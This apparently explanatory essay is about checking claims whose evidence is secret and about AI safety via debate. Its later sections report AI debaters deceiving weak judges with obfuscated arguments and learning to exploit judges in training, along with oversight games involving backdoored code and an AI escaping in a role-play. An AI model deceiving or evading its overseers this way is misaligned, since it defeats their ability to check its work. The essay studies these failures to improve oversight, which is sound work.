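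Many forecasts that matter for decisions are conditional, such as the chance of a recession if a government raises interest rates. If the government doesn't raise them, nobody can score the forecast. If it does and a recession follows, the rise may not have been the cause, since an earlier shock could have caused both. Scoring a claim about cause would require seeing what would have happened without the rise. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. This can show whether a model understands cause and effect in the game, though economies are much harder to predict.

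Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If a model gives a disease outbreak an 80% chance and the health ministry prevents it with a vaccination campaign, the model gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though the warning may have been excellent. A forecast can also score too well because it brings about what it predicts, as when a widely trusted warning of a bank run leads customers to withdraw their money. Forecasting the chance of an outbreak without a campaign would be a fairer test, but nobody can score that forecast once the campaign has taken place. Keeping a forecast secret until the event avoids the problem but prevents anyone from using the warning.

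## How can a claim be checked when its evidence is secret?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on their websites (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The new US "post-quantum" standards, which should withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. The companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

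A search for sources on these weaknesses would end in "insufficient evidence", as it would for an unproved conjecture. But settling a conjecture takes new work, whereas people at two companies and several government agencies already have the evidence for this claim. Outsiders have to decide whether to believe them, or find a way for them to show the claim is true without revealing the evidence.

People keep evidence secret for different reasons. A company may hide how it trained a model because competitors could copy it. A hospital can't publish the patient records behind a finding about a drug. Publishing a security flaw may help attackers. The reason affects how long the evidence has to stay secret. A flaw can become public once everyone has fixed it, but patient records may have to stay private permanently.

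### What outsiders can conclude about the cryptography claim

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery two days before the companies' statement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) connects his remarks to the two companies' findings.

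This is less independent than it sounds. Whitehouse said the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and the US agencies had learned of it from the companies. The public doesn't know whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. The reassurance about the threat also came partly from the companies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said in a joint statement on 2 December that they had made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies".

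It is still reasonable to believe that a real weakness exists. If it didn't, two rival companies and two governments would all have to be wrong or lying, and the agencies employ people who could spot a bad argument. The companies are also moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were going to switch anyway. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

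Outsiders know much less about how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the discoveries break any system completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Axios reported that AI companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. This is compatible with "no immediate threat" if the extra computing power is far out of reach, but it would be worrying if somebody could assemble it next year. The joint statement also doesn't specify how much of the work the models did.

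Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts said on 3 December there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence, but a lack of public evidence is little help in judging a claim when the people who hold the evidence have decided not to publish it.

The silence of specialists is equally uninformative. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that academic cryptographers had said little about the private findings and that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did express confidence in the post-quantum algorithms, but it seems to have been referring to research that Anthropic had already published. Rumours spread in the absence of details, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report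 in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged while investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

Some disputes of this kind never get settled in public. In 2014, Soghoian recalls, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a flaw in popular encryption software, for at least two years and had used it. The report cited two anonymous sources. The NSA denied the claim, so readers had to decide whether to trust unnamed sources or a secretive agency.

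### Letting a trusted inspector look

The simplest way to check a claim with secret evidence is to show the evidence to someone both sides trust. Suppose a company claims that it did not train its model on any questions from a public exam. The company and the exam's authors choose an inspector, who promises confidentiality, searches the training data for the questions and publishes only the result. If the inspector reports no match, outsiders still have to trust the inspector's honesty and skill, and assume that the company handed over all the data.

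Anthropic (2026) uses this method for flaws that its models find in open-source software. It engaged six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw they review, judge whether it is real and rate its severity. Anthropic published these counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
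| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. Anthropic hired the firms, which might make them a little too willing to confirm findings. It also sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without the firms' review, and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainers provide a second check because they have no reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. The 629 fixes are therefore stronger evidence than the 6,009 confirmations, although they undercount the real flaws because fixing takes time.

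### Publishing a code now and the text later

A commitment is a published code that fixes a secret text without revealing it. A hash function produces the code by turning a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the text or to find two texts with the same code.

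To make a commitment, a company writes down its secret, adds a long random string and publishes the hash of the two together. When the need for secrecy ends, the company publishes the secret and the random string. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the original.

The random string protects secrets that are easy to guess. Without it, if the text were just "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. With a 128-bit random string, they would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for each word.

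Anthropic's ledger of software flaws contains 7,349 such hashes, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity rating after that report, and the software's name and the type of flaw once the disclosure period has ended. Attackers therefore don't get a list of unfixed flaws, but anyone can later check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten its account of what it found.

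The commitment proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and has not changed since. It may not prove the "date committed" beside the hash, because Anthropic takes that date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. An independent copy of the ledger, such as one in a web archive, is more reliable evidence of when a finding existed.

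A commitment also doesn't show that the text is true, since a false report can be hashed too. A dishonest forecaster could commit to all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, then reveal only the correct one. A complete public list of commitments guards against this. Anthropic leaves withdrawn entries in its ledger and marks them, so outsiders can count the failures as well as the successes. An honest forecaster can use a commitment for a prediction that would change the outcome if people heard it, by publishing the hash before the event and the forecast afterwards.

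The companies' statement of 5 December contains no hash. If each company had published one before learning of the other's work, outsiders could eventually have confirmed that each had its result by then. Without those hashes, outsiders have to take the word "separately" on trust.

### Proving a statement without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In a standard illustration, Ruth has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Omar thinks they are identical. Omar holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ruth then tells him whether he did. If the balls were identical, she would be right only half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Omar can be confident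 that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Modern versions replace the conversation with a single published proof that anyone can check. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The owner runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can be sure the owner knows two numbers that add up to 5, but can't tell whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

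Google Quantum AI used this kind of proof in March 2026. Its researchers had designed more efficient quantum circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer, for breaking the elliptic curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. No existing quantum computer is powerful enough to run the attack. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, could do it in a few minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates. The researchers wanted people to be able to check the estimate without getting instructions for the attack.

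Google's program took a secret circuit, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and operations. Its public output was a set of upper limits on those counts. Passing is strong evidence that the circuit works on nearly all inputs. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would pass with probability 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about 0.01%. One that failed on one in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time, but the attack can tolerate failures that rare.

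The proof covers only a single addition of two points on the curve, a step that the full attack repeats many times. For that step, one of the circuits needs up to 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations, while the corresponding headline estimate for the whole attack is 90 million. The estimated runtime of a few minutes also depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

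In the specialist discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Ivezic (2026) called the proof arguably stronger than traditional peer review for this type of claim. That is convincing for the circuit, since a reviewer could easily miss an error among 17 million operations. But a reviewer can also question the hardware assumptions, which the proof doesn't cover. Symbolic Software (2026) more cautiously describes the method as a way to check whether the estimate is plausible.

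The difference matters because some of the researchers disclose in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that they own cryptocurrencies, including ones that use post-quantum cryptography. Readers don't need to trust them about the circuit but have to judge the hardware assumptions for themselves.

They also have to trust the checking program, just as users of Lean have to trust its kernel. Trail of Bits forged a proof that the original code accepted. Google has since fixed the code, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

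The secret lasted about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, used the Google team's earlier papers to work out circuits with similar resource requirements, then published them. Anyone can now check the claim against the published circuits.

Gidney, who found the improvement and helped write Google's paper, now thinks the team should have published openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can help others find it, and that the announcement shows criminals whom to threaten. This secret was easier than most to uncover because the key idea was already in print, but Gidney would not have expected it to last long anyway. His first two reasons also apply to the December announcement, even without a proof, although the companies have revealed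 much less about where to look.

A zero-knowledge proof might not have suited the December findings, because it hides the method but not the statement being proved. The companies would have had to name at least one affected algorithm, which they have declined to do. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier attacks found with AI, explains that complete attacks are extremely easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A company could demonstrate such an attack without sharing its code by recovering keys that other people had generated. If a discovery only somewhat shortens an attack that would still take impossibly long to run, it can't be demonstrated, and specialists have to examine the mathematics.

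### Running the check on sealed data

Producing a zero-knowledge proof is slow and takes a lot of computing power because the owner has to prove every step of the computation. A large job, such as searching all of a model's training data, may take less computing power on a processor with sealed memory that even the machine's owner can't read.

Suppose the exam's authors also have a private set of questions, and neither they nor the company will show the other their data. They agree on a program that searches the training data for the questions and reports only the number of matches. The processor loads the program and signs a hash of it with a key the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature to confirm the machine is running the agreed program. They then send their data encrypted, and the processor decrypts it inside the sealed memory, runs the search and releases the number.

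If the answer is zero, the agreed program found no matches in the data it received. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way into the chip. Cryptographers can avoid the need for this trust by computing directly on encrypted data, but that is usually far slower.

Neither method shows that the company supplied the right data, since the company could leave out the files that contain the exam. If the company committed to its dataset by publishing a hash when training began, the program can check the supplied data against that hash. The exam's authors would still need evidence that the company trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. They would also have to decide what counts as a match, because a search for exact wording would miss rephrased questions.

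### What laboratories report about their own models

Most claims by AI companies about their internal work come with none of these safeguards. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

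OpenAI has the records and knows far more about this than any outsider, but it also benefits from appearing to lead its competitors. Still, the 25% figure makes the report more believable, because a company that wanted only to impress people could have left it out.

A rate like this also depends on which tasks the researchers give the agents. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and these rates never change. The overall rate would still double from 23% to 46% if the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. An inspector could test this by drawing a random sample of tasks from each of the two months and grading their difficulty by the same standard.

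When a company publishes nothing, outsiders often rely on estimates from public clues, which can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

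Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which suggests one way such estimates can fail. Suppose an analyst knows how much computation an older model needed to reach a certain test score and assumes that a new model with the same score needed as much. If better algorithms have cut the requirement to a third, the estimate will be three times the true figure. A fact-checker who looked up every public fact behind the estimate could still find them all correct.

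Kaplan's correction itself rests on secret evidence, and he made it while arguing about how governments and companies should pace AI development. It is still better evidence than the outside estimates, because Anthropic knows how much computation it used. An inspector with access to Anthropic's training logs could confirm the figure without publishing the logs.

### How much can outside evaluators see?

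The access a company grants limits what an auditor can establish. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal numbers, so the auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behavior, study how the model reaches its answers, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as code, data and internal test results.

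Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests alone are not enough, because an auditor who tries thousands of prompts may still miss the one that causes a failure. Companies worry that deeper access would leak their secrets, but Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work on the company's premises, under legal agreements, or through software that lets them run tests without copying the model.

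Black-box access is useless for checking many of the claims in this section. Nobody can find out by prompting a model what share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed in October, or how many operations Anthropic used in training. Both figures describe what happened inside a company, so checking them requires its records.

Some outside access exists. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025, but only models already available to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of those findings to match the latest version of the group's report. The mistake may have been trivial, but it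 is a good reason to let evaluators publish their own reports, so readers don't have to rely on the company's summary.

The US government appears to see much more. According to Constantin, Axios describes the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as working like "a secret regulatory regime". Such oversight may be enough for the government's own decisions, but it gives the public another verdict to take on trust. Soghoian's account of the cryptographers suggests that independent experts may leave the public in the same position, because they risk losing their access if they speak publicly about what they have seen.

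## Can an overseer judge a claim by hearing AI systems argue about it?

Sometimes an overseer has to judge a claim with no proof to check, no affordable experiment to run and no time to wait. Suppose an AI system analyses a city's traffic data and concludes that a tram line would reduce congestion more than bus lanes would for the same money. Nobody has published a study of this city, the council votes next month, and the analysis runs to thousands of lines of code. The overseer could ask the system to defend its conclusion, but the system might well defend it convincingly even if it was wrong.

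In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person. A debater wins only if the judge picks its side, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge has to understand only the narrow point that the argument comes down to, not the whole question.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

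Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice and Bob are AI systems, and Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count the whole range. Alice therefore has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range. Bob chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process with that half.

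| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. The judge's only other task was to check that each pair of counts added up to the count before it. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong half to choose. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

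Arguments about practical work can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation, the second challenges one call to a software library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version works differently. A person can settle this by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

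In the tram case, the critic might object that the analysis treated school holidays as ordinary weeks, and the judge could look up the dates. The debate leaves out every other objection, which is a problem only if the critic has missed a better one.

### What the theory promises

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, makes the idea more precise. In this version, a program that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve the problems in the class P on its own. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, it can also handle the class NP, which includes many problems whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check.

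Adding an opponent lets the judge decide harder questions. The judge now accepts a claim if Alice can make a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge still agrees with her. In each further exchange, Alice must again have a statement that works against every reply. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting primes and playing Go perfectly with a limited number of turns.

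The result assumes that the debaters always make the best possible argument, which may take unlimited computing power, and that they don't secretly cooperate. It also assumes that the judge never gets the final step wrong and that any evidence the debaters reveal is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. For the same reason, debate can't settle many of the claims companies make about their own secret data unless the judge can see the part in dispute.

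Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. Their hopes for debates with human judges depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested by experiment.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, weakened the assumption about computing power by designing debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge, as the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues explains. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

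### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, experiments with human debaters and judges showed that the dishonest side could win by using an argument that must contain a mistake, although neither debater knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is not prime without finding any factors. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of those two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing where the factors are, and they are extremely hard to find. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, almost every range the judge examines will contain no factor.

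Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because an error in the short proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about physics. They thought that for every physics question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind that looked like an honest one.

The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim implies the answer. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten independent subclaims like this, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. The argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but even the debater doesn't know which subclaim is false.

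An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so an overseer can't identify a dishonest argument by its length alone. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few. This excludes a lot of expert knowledge. A specialist who has seen hundreds of similar cases may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

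### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, says whether his figure is too high or too low, and then splits that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges one small question. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but she earns it only if she got the direction right.

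Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

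But Bob can also use this tactic against a true claim, by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. An honest Alice is sure to overcome this only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

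Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that errors reverse the conclusion is at most 4%. A 100-step proof, however, fails if any step fails, so its ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step is then compatible with the proof being certainly wrong, as it would be if exactly one step were false but it were unknown which.

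The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The protocol rejects a true claim if the only available argument for it is unstable, but this error doesn't lead the overseer to accept a false claim.

Another limit is that the bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so each round can contain only a few. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It shows that training with these rewards should push a model towards correct answers, but not that the judge will reach the right verdict on one particular report about trams. The main theorem has already needed one correction. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found an error in an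 earlier version and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, while the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. Over three rounds, each debater argued for a different answer and could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and responded to questions.

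| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the language-model judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is worrying for everyday use, because a person questioning a chatbot about its own answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that in earlier tests with people, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

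*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

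Khan and colleagues' experiment had a source to draw on, which some claims lack. The debaters worked partly as a search engine, finding the best passages for each side. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a debater on the wrong side could otherwise invent a different story. Irving and colleagues' first experiment also had a source, though it was hidden. Two agents revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify the digit. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but every pixel was genuine.

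An unrecorded claim may still have evidence that debaters can quote. If the tram analysis comes with its data, code and run logs, a critic can point to a line and the judge can confirm that it is there. The reading experiments are reasonable evidence that debate would help here. They are very weak evidence that it would help with a forecast about 2040, where each side can tell a plausible story and the judge has nothing to check it against.

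### Debates without a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote and defended a solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the judge's score changed when it heard both the proposer and the critic instead of only the proposer. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

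| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

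The two small changes were not statistically significant. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

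Most of the gain came from rejecting bad solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so an overseer may get most of the benefit from a single critique, which takes much less work than a full debate. But a critique of a tram forecast can't include a failing test input, as a good critique of a program can. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to work that software can't check.

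Carro and colleagues' study is closer to the overseer's position because it used 507 people as judges and gave the debaters no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

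The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was unimpressive. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 judges answering correctly, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy, where 39 of 80 judges were correct in the end, could also be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

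Combining judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a larger pool of individual judgements, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold, so an overseer who required it would leave most questions undecided.

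The results for language-model judges were mixed. With no assigned starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. Letting copies of the same model discuss the debate didn't help. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Larger panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so an overseer who wants several AI judges should probably use different models.

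Developers can also use debate to train models. In a 2026 experiment described by Carro and colleagues, training against a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. The facts in Carro and colleagues' debates were obscure but published, so the debater on the correct side could have learned them in training. Neither side would have that advantage with a new finding. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a more relevant motivating example, an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science research project. To test debate on such work, researchers could ask judges to decide before an experiment is run, then score them against the results.

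### What happens as the gap grows?

Today's judges are often only slightly weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what would happen with a larger gap. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

so a player 400 points behind should win about one game in 11. They had language models play four oversight games against each other, fitted lines relating each model's general rating to its skill at each game, and used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed at a general gap of 400 points.

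| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one player who is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it is far higher than the rates for the other games. The estimates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger, with debate levelling off near 50%.

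The slopes are more encouraging for debate. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. On another set of yes-or-no questions, neither side's general ability made much difference. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger attackers succeeded more often, while stronger overseers did only slightly better.

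Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Smaller gaps in strength make each stage easier, but every stage has to work. If three stages each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time. The figures in the table already assume the best number of stages. They are rough because they extrapolate from simple games in which the researchers had told the models to deceive. A model that had learned deception in training might behave differently.

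### Is judging easier than producing?

Debate is useful only if judging an argument takes less ability than producing one. Leike (2022) argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

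Leike's example from research is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, and the experts who rated AI-written research ideas before anyone had tried them predicted the results poorly.

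Wentworth replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that these examples come from problems people already know how to check. A counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. The same difficulty arises when someone has to rule out every possible flaw, as in checking that software is secure.

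One commenter on the post objects that an overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the overseer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The commenter adds that even a security flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This is a good argument for using AI critics. The AI readers of Masullo's draft helped this way by giving specialists specific passages to examine.

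Another commenter answers that confirming a flaw doesn't show that there are no others. Leike partly accepts this objection. He warns that work designed to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge, and says it is unclear how much easier evaluation remains without real-world feedback. Obfuscated arguments are an extreme case, because even the critic can't find the flaw.

The disagreement matters most when a critic finds nothing wrong. As with an AI reader that finds no error in a paper, a critic's failure to find a flaw is good evidence for a claim only if the critic usually catches false claims. A critic that catches most ordinary mistakes may catch very few in obfuscated arguments, and when it misses one, the overseer sees only that it raised no objection, just as with a sound argument. To find out how often a critic misses false claims, the overseer needs to test it on claims already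 known to be true or false.

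## When can success on checkable claims justify trust in the rest?

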